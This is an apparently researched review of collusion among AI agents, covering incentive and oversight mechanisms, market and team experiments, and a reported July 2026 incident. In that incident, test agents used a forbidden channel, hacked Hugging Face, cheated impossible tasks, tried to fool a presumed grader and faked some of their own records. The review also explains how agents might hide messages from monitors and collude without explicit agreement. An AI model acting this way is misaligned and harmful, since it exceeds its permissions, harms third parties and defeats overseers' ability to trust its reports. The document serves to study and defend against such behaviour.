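The coupled rewards of Bergemann and colleagues are less vulnerable to collusion than their peer scores. In the example, one agent prefers to reserve 0.2 too much computing capacity and the other 0.6 too little. The overseer's loss is 0.0032 when they choose separately. If they choose the amounts that maximise their combined payoff, they reserve about 0.18 and 0.22 too little, and the loss rises 25-fold to 0.081, still far below the 0.40 it would be without coupled rewards. Heavier penalties would reduce the loss from collusion only to 0.08, because they move both agents towards the average of their biases, which is 0.2 too little.

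This plan lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.109 and raises the second's by 0.202, so the second agent has to compensate the first. It can do so only if at least 54% of what it pays reaches the first agent. If the agents cannot pay each other, any agreement that leaves both better off moves both amounts closer to the true need, so it also benefits the overseer. In this example, the overseer should therefore care more about preventing transfers than about preventing conversation. Preventing transfers would not be enough if training had made the agents care about their combined payoff, since they would then carry out the plan without compensation.

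### What holds an agreement together

Courts will not enforce an illegal cartel agreement, so its members usually rely on the prospect of future dealings, and the two testers could do the same. If one agent breaks their agreement to report H, it gains 2/9 on that release but loses 1/9 on each later release if both then return to honest reporting. The agreement therefore survives if the agents expect to test at least two more releases together, that is, if the chance of another release after each one is at least two-thirds.

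The agents also have to notice when one of them cheats. Under the original scores, an agent reporting H immediately finds out that the other has cheated, because its own score falls from 7/9 to 1/9. If the firm reveals the scores only after every ten releases, an agent can cheat ten times before the other responds. The agreement then survives only if the chance of another release is at least 96%. The firm can also change the agents' partners frequently. Tirole points out that long relationships help people in organisations collude, and suggests this explains why firms use outside consultants and governments move civil servants between posts.

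Repetition also gives the overseer more evidence. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (Aguiar, Venkitasubramaniam and Gupta, 2021) studies two agents whose pay per unit falls as their combined output rises. In one case, with identical agents, each produces 0.25 on average when they compete. If they jointly reduce this to 0.2, each agent's payoff rises from 0.094 to 0.1, ignoring random noise. In the scheme Aguiar and colleagues propose, the overseer compares each agent's average output with the competitive level and penalises both agents from then on if both averages appear to differ from it. They find that this can deter collusion if the relationship continues indefinitely, but not if it lasts for a fixed number of rounds.

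In practice, the overseer may need a lot of data. If random noise in output spans a range of 1, the standard bound requires about 3,000 observations to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% with a threshold halfway between 0.25 and 0.2. The overseer must also know what each agent would produce under competition. Agents that know the threshold could collude slightly less to stay within it.

AI agents may be able to enforce agreements in ways that people can't. The UK AI Security Institute notes that an AI could show another agent some of its code or written reasoning to make a commitment credible. Suppose each tester runs a program that always reports H if the other tester's program is identical, and reports honestly otherwise. If either tester changes its program, the other stops cooperating, so neither can gain by cheating. The side agreement in the original game becomes an equilibrium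 of a larger game in which agents choose programs. The institute doubts that economists' usual equilibrium concepts fit such cases.

A language model's behaviour is hard to read from its parameters, and an agent that receives a description of another agent's code may be unable to verify it. An overseer that runs all the agents can refuse to confirm to any of them what the others are running. Withholding this information gives much less protection against copies that already know they are copies. The same reasoning that would let an overseer give copies only a very small bonus for teamwork also lets them collude without an agreement, because they score more if they all report H than if they are all honest.

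The overseer cannot rely on banning agents from discussing side agreements, because agents may hide messages in ordinary-looking work or coordinate through the timing and order of their actions.

### Sanctions and leniency

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how methods governments use against cartels might apply to AI agents. An overseer can lower a colluding agent's reward, remove some of its tools or communication channels, or exclude it from further work. To deter collusion, the expected penalty must exceed the gain. If the two testers each gain 1/9 per release and the firm detects collusion on 5% of releases, the penalty must exceed about 2.2.

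Penalties are harder to apply to software than to companies. An owner whose agent has a bad record can change the agent slightly and register it as a new one. The overseer may also be unable to tell which agent caused a collusive outcome, or whether the agents colluded at all, since models with similar training can behave alike without coordinating. If the overseer punishes every suspicious pattern, agents may stop cooperating on legitimate work.

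Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first cartel member to report the cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. A similar offer could break up the testers' agreement. If the testers expect to test nine more releases together, the agreement is worth 9 × 1/9 = 1 to each. A reward of 2 for reporting it and a fine of 3 for the other agent give each a reason to report first. The reward should be smaller than the fine, or the agents could profit by making an agreement, reporting it and sharing the difference.

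This offer works less well for copies of one model. If both agents report at the same time and the firm picks the winner at random, each gets −0.5 on average. Copies that expect to make the same choice would therefore both stay silent. Even among different models, a leniency programme needs agents that recognise that they are colluding, and an agent that learned to collude by trial and error may not. The overseer must also be able to verify reports, or agents will falsely accuse their rivals.

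Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that doesn't require a confession. A platform promises extra revenue to the first seller that cuts a collusive price, but pays it only if the other sellers retaliate with price cuts. The promise removes the main risk of cutting prices first. If the sellers believe it, prices fall at once and the platform never has to pay. However, the overseer has to recognise which price is collusive, which may be difficult in a new market where nobody has observed ordinary competition.

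### Independent agents and peer oversight

Using models from different developers should make tacit coordination harder, because each model is less able to predict the others. But models with different parameters may still share training data, blind spots or aims. The overseer needs agents that make different mistakes if they are to check work, and agents that cannot easily coordinate or reward each other if it wants to prevent collusion. A test of one property may reveal little about the other.

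An overseer can also divide up control so that no small group can cause harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines a property called "peer k-oversight". A process has this property if, on every path to a harmful outcome, at least k agents each had a point at which they could have prevented it, whatever the others did. For example, if a release needs approval from two agents, either can block it, so the process has two-oversight. Withstanding k colluding agents takes (k + 1)-oversight, so requiring two approvals protects against one rogue agent but not against two that collude.

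Agents can have this power without an explicit veto. In one of Mohsen and Naumov's examples, six factories take turns to release waste. Each can choose between two of three lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if four factories use it. Three AI agents each control one of the first three factories and one of the last three. After three releases, either each lake has received one load and all the fish are safe, or one lake has received two and only its fish are in danger. Two of the remaining factories could use that lake, and different agents control them, so either agent can save the fish by choosing another lake.

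Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control achieves k-oversight, then a division among just k agents does too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one. In the factory example, two agents are enough if one controls the first three factories and the other controls the last three.

Unlike a leniency programme, peer oversight does not require the overseer to know what the colluding agents want. But the overseer has to map every path to harm in advance, which it can't do if agents have actions it has not foreseen. The remaining agents must also recognise the danger and use their power to stop it. If each of two approvers misses 10% of harmful releases independently, 1% get through, but if they always miss the same ones, 10% get through. Adding the second approver also raises the share of sound releases that are wrongly blocked, from 5% to nearly 10% if each approver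 wrongly blocks 5% independently.

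## Collusion observed among AI agents

The theory of side agreements describes what agents could gain by colluding. Researchers have tested whether AI agents do collude, both in simulated markets and in teams that are supposed to cooperate. An incident in July 2026 also produced records of more than a thousand agents working together against their instructions.

### Two firms under three sets of rules

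In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents run competing firms. In each round, each firm chose how much of two products to make. A product's price was 100 minus half its total output. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and they kept notes from one round to the next.

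If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm could earn 200 more in a single round by adding 20 units of its rival's product, so this division of the market lasts only if the firms expect to meet again.

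The agents played under three sets of rules. The first placed no restraints on them, the second added a fixed text to their prompts forbidding collusion and market division, and the third used a program to monitor the market and punish firms that appeared to have divided it. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than at the competitive level.

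| Rules (90 runs each) | Average rating | Runs rated strong or severe | Runs rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition made little difference on average. The number of severe runs fell from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance. The effect varied by model. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when two copies of Grok-4 Fast played each other, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

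Sanctions lowered the average rating by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, and by 1.21 compared with the prohibition. All six pairings improved. The program began with a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of 200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. A firm could earn credits towards a lower fine by ending the division for two rounds. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

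These fines were large enough to deter an agent that cared only about profit. A firm gains at most 356 a round from dividing the market, while the lowest fine takes 630 of its 1,800. Dividing the market is therefore unprofitable if the program fines the firm in more than 56% of rounds.

The fines may not explain the whole effect. The program also sent both firms a notice each round stating what it was monitoring, whether they were under review and how to recover, whereas agents under the prohibition got only the fixed text. A test with the same notices but no fines would show whether the agents responded to the penalties or just to clearer and more frequent instructions.

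Mixing models from different developers did not reduce collusion. With no rules, the average rating was 2.98 for pairs of copies of the same model and 3.22 for pairs of different models.

### A divided market without higher prices

The ratings measure which firm sells which product, and a firm can specialise without raising prices. The market in *Institutional AI* is based on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents played for 50 rounds. When the firms had different costs, the low-cost firm took over its cheaper product in all ten reported runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that those agents often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other.

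At those quantities the price is 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3. Each firm earns 1,437.5 a round, slightly less than it would by competing. Yet this outcome would count as severe collusion on the *Institutional AI* scale, because both firms specialise far more than competitors would. It would not harm customers unless one firm later used its dominance to raise the price.

The profits in *Institutional AI* raise the same doubt. With no rules, the two firms earned a combined 79,829 in an average run. Two competing firms would together earn 2,889 per round, so they would take 27.6 rounds to earn as much. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.6, but this figure appears to compare the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from one round. If the runs lasted more than 27 rounds, the agents earned less than competing firms would have. They may have learned to avoid each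 other's products without learning to restrict output, the part of collusion that harms customers.

The sanctions also depend on the same measures of concentration and specialisation as the ratings. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that agents changed the behaviour the program punished, but not that customers paid less.

Research on simpler programs had already produced mixed results. Pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high in a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite work in which some other learning rules converge on the competitive outcome in markets where firms choose quantities, and a 2023 study by Abada and Lambin which suggests that some apparent collusion comes from algorithms that have not explored their options properly. For example, an agent that has stopped trying its rival's product may look as if it is keeping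 an agreement.

### A private channel inside a team

Agents on a cooperative team share a goal, so collusion means some of them pursue another goal at the team's expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with teams that assign software tasks, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. The agents exchange messages and then each choose an action. Because the researchers know the reward for every combination of actions, they can calculate what each agent would have gained by choosing differently.

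They call this missed gain an agent's "regret". To measure collusion in actions, they subtract the average regret of the suspected colluders from that of the other agents. For example, if two colluders have chosen their best available tasks and each of their colleagues could have gained 3 by switching, the colluders' advantage is 3. To measure collusion in conversation, a separate model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5.

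In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel, without suggesting that the pair collude. They tested 19 models on ten versions of the task and compared the results with those of the same teams using only a public channel. In another condition, they told the pair to maximise its own combined reward.

Without that instruction, the private channel raised the average conversation score by 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The colluders' advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment found no reliable gain. It increased in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. Nakamura and colleagues state in their abstract that most models show a propensity to collude in this test, but the results support this claim only for what the agents wrote.

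Even the evidence from the messages is weak. One of the judge's three prompts assigns a score of 2 to mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one published example from a private channel, an agent tells its partner which task it has chosen, suggests others that might suit the partner, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. Conversations like this could produce a small rise in the score. The private channel also gives the pair an extra opportunity to talk, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication.

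### Agents that plan to collude and then do not

Models that talked more about colluding did not gain more from it. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the changes in the two measures was −0.24 without the instruction to favour the pair and −0.14 with it. Neither differs reliably from zero. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then choose ordinary actions.

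The agents sometimes seemed unable to carry out a plan. When the researchers let two colluding Kimi-K2 agents choose first, the pair did little better than before, although better tasks were available. Urging the pair to deceive and manipulate its colleagues also produced a smaller advantage than simply telling it to maximise its reward.

Some models showed little collusion of any kind. The private channel did not raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's conversation score, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained little advantage in any of the three kinds of task, even when instructed to favour the pair. Larger models tended to gain less from a private channel than smaller ones. In a follow-up with 50 versions of the task, GPT-4.1-mini's advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues had picked this model because its first result was large, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

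The damage from collusion may depend more on which agents collude than on how many do. In the hospital task, the most powerful agent controls the shared supplies. When the researchers told a pair that included this agent to sabotage the hospital at the pair's own expense, the team's overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 in the milder conditions. Two ordinary departments given the same instruction did less damage.

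The network that connects the agents also affects the result. Nakamura and colleagues tested teams in which every agent could message every other, teams connected in a chain or through one central agent, and teams connected by three kinds of random network. They had some agents repeat a false claim that one colleague was unavailable for meetings. In most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the team's schedule suffered less. When each liar targeted a different colleague, agents in fully connected and centralised teams often rejected the claims because they could check them with colleagues nearby in the network.

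Persuasion helped only some colluders. In a fully connected team, claiming to be in charge reduced the average regret of Kimi-K2 colluders from 4.9 to 2.2 but raised that of GPT-4o-mini colluders from 4.3 to 6.4. Each result comes from only five versions of the task, so an overseer should not rely on either result. Nakamura and colleagues also report that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims each reduced collusion significantly.

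### The July 2026 incident

All of these agents acted in small games that researchers had designed. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated on a much larger scale, though no one had planned it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI agents, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

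OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. But about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared system for installing software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

An internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. Its technical report traces the behaviour to more than two months before the incident and concludes that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reported in August 2026. The report also claims that the guardrails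 on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own judgement, since METR did not assess the company's safeguards.

### How agents came to join

METR can reconstruct the sequence of events fairly well, because it was able to trace most messages to the agents that wrote them:

1. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with these tasks began to look for ways to cheat.
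2. Some noticed traces of other agents in the shared system. On 8 July one of them left a message asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.
3. The agents soon found a way to produce a correct answer to any task. However, they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. They therefore started joint projects to fool this grader.
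4. An agent with a large remaining budget began to hand out work. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.
5. On 11 July one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, where the group hoped to learn how the grader worked. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the attack then faded. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

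METR identified 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them took part. This is a better measure of participation than 700 out of 1,200, because many of the 1,200 were not running when the attack began. One agent declined entirely after concluding that another had probably uploaded malicious material to Hugging Face. Others may have stayed out because they refused, were busy with something else or had run out of budget.

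The 90% figure applies only to agents that had chosen to use a forbidden channel. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it gave METR by searching for that channel, so they contain little evidence about the tens of thousands of agents that never used it. Some of those agents may have found the messages and ignored them.

### Rewards, instructions and other agents

The agents had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. They cheated anyway, but their belief that somebody would enforce the instruction influenced nearly everything they did. OpenAI had not set up a grader that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

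In the simulated market, sanctions made agents stop the behaviour that triggered them. The market program had access to exactly what each firm produced, and the firms could not falsify it. At OpenAI, the expected penalty led agents to try to hide what they had done. At least 20% of those METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their own records, and about 7% faked some entries, though the cases METR found were all small tests. Sanctions are therefore likely to work much less well if agents can tamper with the evidence.

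The agents looked for a cheat because they wanted to pass, but that desire does not explain all of their cooperation. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn about the grader. One described its contribution as altruistic. Others had less to lose, as recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and told at least one that it had no score left to protect. An agent that had proposed one of these experiments later cancelled its own, after estimating that the experiment had more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's result and less than a 5% chance of being useful.

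*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the grader worked. Some wanted answers to their own tasks, and others wanted login details or computing resources for the group. METR adds that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they accepted work from strangers, but METR did not investigate this explanation.

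These explanations rely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise them. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that some summaries were deliberately misleading.

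### Agreement, imitation or a shared disposition

Agents sometimes cooperated by explicit agreement. They accepted assignments, asked each other to hold off from certain changes, and allowed time for objections. One agent offered to keep a shared file available if another would do the same, and the other agreed. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing keys that let others check who had signed a message. These agreements were often unreliable. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead, and another acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

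Agents also copied each other. METR traced the use of personal mailboxes on the message board, and one agent's reasoning shows that it adopted the idea after inspecting another agent's mailbox. But two agents had earlier invented mailboxes about five hours apart, the second apparently unaware of the first. The founder of the main message board also did not know that other agents had already started a separate one. Copies of one model with similar tasks had the same ideas, which is good evidence of a shared disposition.

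A shared disposition would also explain why the agreements needed so little enforcement. Many agents at OpenAI helped the group just before they stopped running, when nobody could repay or punish them. They also had little reason to compete, because one agent's success did not lower another's score. Changing the agents' partners frequently might break up a cartel that depends on future rewards, but it would probably have done little to stop the collusion here.

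In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as a single agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts its behaviour. The goal has to be informative, since any behaviour fits a goal that values every outcome equally. The OpenAI agents partly fit this description. Hundreds changed projects when a more promising way to learn about the grader appeared, but the agents also overwrote each other's work and broke agreed pauses. Testing this properly would mean changing the group's circumstances and checking whether it adapted as a single agent would.

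### From simulated markets to deployed systems

The market experiments are a poor guide to how much harm deployed agents would cause, because they used small models from 2025 and a market with two firms, a fixed demand curve and no new competitors. Their finding about written prohibitions seems more likely to carry over, because the OpenAI agents also ignored a clear written rule when they had a strong reason to break it. But neither case shows that instructions never work. The prohibition helped with Grok-4 Fast, and nobody knows how many OpenAI agents obeyed their instructions and never appeared in METR's data.

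The incident happened in a real network and harmed a real company, but the conditions were unusual. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, had reduced their safeguards and had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. Agents that handle purchases or customer requests would rarely face all of these conditions at once, though they may well face impossible tasks and share systems with copies of themselves.

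Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the test with solvable tasks, without a message board, or with models that had not been trained to collaborate. They cannot easily do this with the model that led the attack. METR was unable to run it, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers can no longer access it.

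## Mechanisms for agents that learn by trial

Most of the theory so far assumes that agents work out an equilibrium from the rules before they act. The agents in the simulated market instead kept notes and adjusted their output from round to round. Training changes a model in a similar way. An overseer of such agents has to ask where the adjustment leads and how long it takes.

### Regret

An agent's regret is the reward it would have earned by repeating its best single action in every round, given what the others did, minus the reward it earned. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round falls to zero in the long run. With many standard algorithms, total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of what it was after 100.

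The record of play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint choices from which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. Every ordinary equilibrium fits this definition, but other patterns do too, so the learners may not reach an ordinary equilibrium.

For example, the only equilibrium in rock, paper, scissors is for both players to choose at random, and they then tie a third of the time. Suppose instead that both players choose rock, then paper, then scissors, and keep repeating this cycle. Each tie is worth 0. A player that had always chosen rock would have tied, lost and won in turn, which also averages 0, so neither player has any regret. Two copies of one model could easily fall into a similar pattern. If both start with rock and then always choose whatever would have done best against the other's past choices,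 they tie in every round, and their average regret still falls to zero. If the three choices were files to review, an overseer might rely on the two agents to pick different files two-thirds of the time, but they would always pick the same one.

Learners can also reach an equilibrium that the overseer doesn't want. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) simulates a stag hunt from four starting points, and from three of them the learners settle on the equilibrium that is worse for both. With a bonus of 2.2 each, Winter's three agents would also drift towards shirking if they began by working half the time and adjusted gradually, because an agent gains from working only if each colleague works at least 91% of the time.

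### Earlier schemes with learners

Winter's ranked bonuses still work, because agents need no foresight to respond to them. A learns to work first, followed by B and then C. But the size of the small sums that break ties now matters. If working is better for A by only 0.01, and A's total regret after T rounds can be as high as √T, A may have shirked in up to a tenth of the first million rounds. With an advantage of 0.1, that limit falls to a tenth after only 10,000 rounds. Giving all three agents that advantage raises the total bonuses from 14 to 15.4.

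The cheaper scheme for agents that work in sequence loses its guarantee when agents learn by trial. If everyone starts by shirking, C never sees A and B work, so it never learns that working would then benefit it, and no agent has any regret. The overseer could solve this by training the agents in reverse order, first training C on runs where A and B work, mixed with some where they don't, then training B alongside the trained C, and finally training A.

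### Steering learners with payments

When the intended outcome is already an equilibrium, an overseer can steer learners to it with payments that become very small on average. Zhang and colleagues assume that the overseer knows the game and a limit on each agent's regret, and that it can pay agents but not charge them. When agents choose simultaneously, their rule pays an agent a small bonus for taking the intended action, and adds compensation if another agent deviates, large enough to cover any loss the deviation could cause.

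In the workspace example, each vendor gains 2 if both join and loses 4 if it joins alone. Suppose the vendors decide again each day and the firm charges no fee. The firm pays each vendor a small daily bonus for joining, plus 4 if the other vendor stays out. Joining is then always better than staying out, by at least the bonus. With a larger bonus, the vendors learn to join faster, but the firm pays more on every day that both join. The table shows the best compromise if each vendor's total regret is at most √T.

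| Days (T) | Daily bonus | Days a vendor stays out, at most | Average daily payment per vendor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 5% | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 1.6% | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.04 |

The upper limits on the average payment and the share of days off target both fall in proportion to T^(−1/4), so reducing them tenfold takes 10,000 times as many days. Real learners may do much better. In the theorem, the overseer fixes the bonus at the start based on how long it expects to run the scheme. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead adjusted the bonus during the run based on how far the agents still were from the target.

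The total payment keeps growing even as the average falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every kind of no-regret learner. Their proof uses learners that return to the bad equilibrium whenever the current payments allow it. The overseer has to pay each time to move them away, so a fixed budget eventually runs out.

### What the overseer must see

To use the scheme, an overseer must know which agents took the intended action. The firm knows this because it can see which vendors join, but an overseer that sees only whether a project succeeded does not.

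Observation becomes harder when agents act in several steps. If the overseer knows each agent's whole strategy, including what it would have done in situations that never arose, Zhang and colleagues obtain the same rate as before, and no single payment has to be large. If the overseer sees only what happened, no fixed cap on individual payments works in every game. The overseer may have to pay the compensation at a point that play rarely reaches, so the payment must be very large to influence the agent. Steering is possible if the cap can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the guaranteed average payment falls only in proportion to T^(−1/8), so reducing it tenfold would take 100 million times as many rounds.

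An overseer of AI agents may be able to fill this gap by running copies of an agent in the situations that didn't arise. This works only if the copies behave as the original would have, which is doubtful when they can recognise a test.

If the intended equilibrium requires agents to randomise, payments alone may not be enough, and the overseer must also recommend actions to them. If it does so and knows the agents' whole strategies, it can search for the best equilibrium while steering them, at a rate of T^(−1/6).

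The experimental results were better than the theory requires. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues tested, a cap of about 8 was enough for the learners to reach the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds, where the game's own payoffs were at most 1. But these learners were algorithms built to minimise regret, which language models are not guaranteed to do.

### Contracts for reinforcement learners

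Steering becomes cheap because agents have no reason to leave the target once they reach it. If the target is not an equilibrium, the overseer has to keep paying. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study how it can learn what to pay. Their agents learn by reinforcement, adjusting to rewards over a task with many steps. At each step, the overseer offers a contract that states what it will pay for each possible result, and the agent then acts. The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

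1. Start with any payment policy, such as paying nothing.
2. Hold that policy fixed and find the agent's best behaviour under it.
3. Hold the agent's responses fixed and find the overseer's best payments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the payments stop changing.

For a task with T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 repetitions. Each repetition settles the choices one step further back from the end, like the reverse training described above.

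One of their examples has two steps. At each step, a costly action gives a good result 90% of the time and a free action does so 10% of the time. The costly action costs the agent 0.8, and a good result is worth about 1.56 to the overseer. A payment of 1 for each good result is just enough to make the agent choose the costly action, because choosing it over the free one then raises the agent's expected pay by 0.8, which equals its cost. The overseer keeps an average total of 1 over the two steps, compared with 0.31 if it pays nothing.

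The overseer could get 1.06 by threatening to offer no payment at the second step after a bad first result. The agent would then have another reason to do well at the first step, so a first payment of 0.9 would be enough. The algorithm does not find this contract because the threat is not credible. After a bad result, the overseer would do better to offer the second payment anyway.

In larger tasks, both sides must learn by trial and will make errors. A payment that is slightly too small can lead the agent to choose a different action, so Ivanov and colleagues suggest adding small extra payments, which they call "nudging". In randomly generated games, the learned policy came within 1–2% of the best possible payoff even without nudging, although it picked the right action to encourage in only about 90% of situations.

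They then tested two agents in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other. Their combined reward is highest if each collects only its own colour, but each gains by taking any coin it can reach. The contracts make the recommended behaviour best for each player whatever the other does, since learners may not settle on the equilibrium the overseer prefers.

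During training, the players' combined score matched the best possible, and the payments came to just over 30% of it. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new players from scratch under the learned contracts. The scores and payments stayed close to their earlier values, and the new players followed the recommendations 80–90% of the time. Paying players a constant share of the combined score, with the same total payment, worked much less well because it paid too much in some situations and too little in others.

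This is good evidence that contracts can still work with new learners, at least when they resemble the old ones. But while learning the contracts, the overseer could see the players' estimates of each action's value. It could also see both players' actions, so the experiment does not test hidden effort in a team. On a smaller grid, the contracts needed a form of nudging to work well.

### Rehiring instead of penalties

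An overseer can also motivate agents through its choice of whom to hire next. In *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024) let the overseer offer a contract to one agent, or none, in each round. The agents care about all future rounds. The overseer chooses among them with a monotone bandit algorithm. A bandit algorithm learns which of several options gives the best results by trying them, and it is monotone if a better result for one agent never lowers that agent's chance of being chosen later.

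Suppose output equals effort, an agent keeps 40% of its output, and effort a reduces its payoff by a²/2. An agent with a guaranteed job would choose an effort of 0.4. If each extra unit of effort also gave the agent two more rounds of work, it would choose 0.54. The overseer gets more effort under the same contract, without fines.

Collina and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the overseer's average payoff is at least what it would have got by guaranteeing the best agent in hindsight the same contract for every round. They call this a form of "policy regret" because the comparison accounts for how the agent might behave differently if its job were guaranteed. The result holds even if the agents are wrong about future conditions.

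A second result covers contracts under which an agent owes money after a bad round, as when a fund manager shares losses as well as gains. The overseer keeps a running balance for each agent, settles it at the end and forgives any debt. Forgiveness could encourage careless work, so the overseer needs a stricter algorithm with no "swap regret", meaning that it could not have gained much by switching to some other option every time it chose a particular agent. An agent with a large debt would have lost the overseer money overall, and the overseer would have done better to hire nobody in the rounds when it chose that agent. The algorithm rules out large missed gains of this kind, so debts stay small.

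These guarantees assume that each agent's effort does not depend on what the other agents did in earlier rounds. Collina and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists, but agents could also reach other equilibria, in which they threaten each other or take turns doing poor work. The benchmark is the performance of an agent with a guaranteed job, so the guarantees are weak when the contract would barely motivate such an agent.

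### Learning the reward rule

Peer scoring requires the overseer to know what each agent believes about the others. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows how an overseer can learn this from the agents' reports. In the main example, several agents label a series of images. An agent may guess or lie to avoid the effort of looking at an image, and the overseer normally never learns the correct label.

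The overseer cannot simply experiment with reward rules, because a bad rule would make agents lie and corrupt the data the overseer learns from. Instead, it keeps a range of possible beliefs that fit the reports so far, and pays enough to make honesty worthwhile under all of them. As reports accumulate, the range narrows and the payments fall. With N agents and T tasks, the total cost of not knowing the beliefs at the start grows as N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The excess cost per task therefore falls to about a tenth when the number of tasks rises a hundredfold. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive mechanism can improve on this rate in the worst case.

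Honest reporting is an equilibrium with high probability throughout the series of tasks, but the scheme assumes that the agents' skills and the mix of tasks do not change, and that agents care only about their reward for the current task. An agent that looked further ahead might misreport early to keep later rewards high. A model that is trained further during the series would break the assumption of fixed skills.

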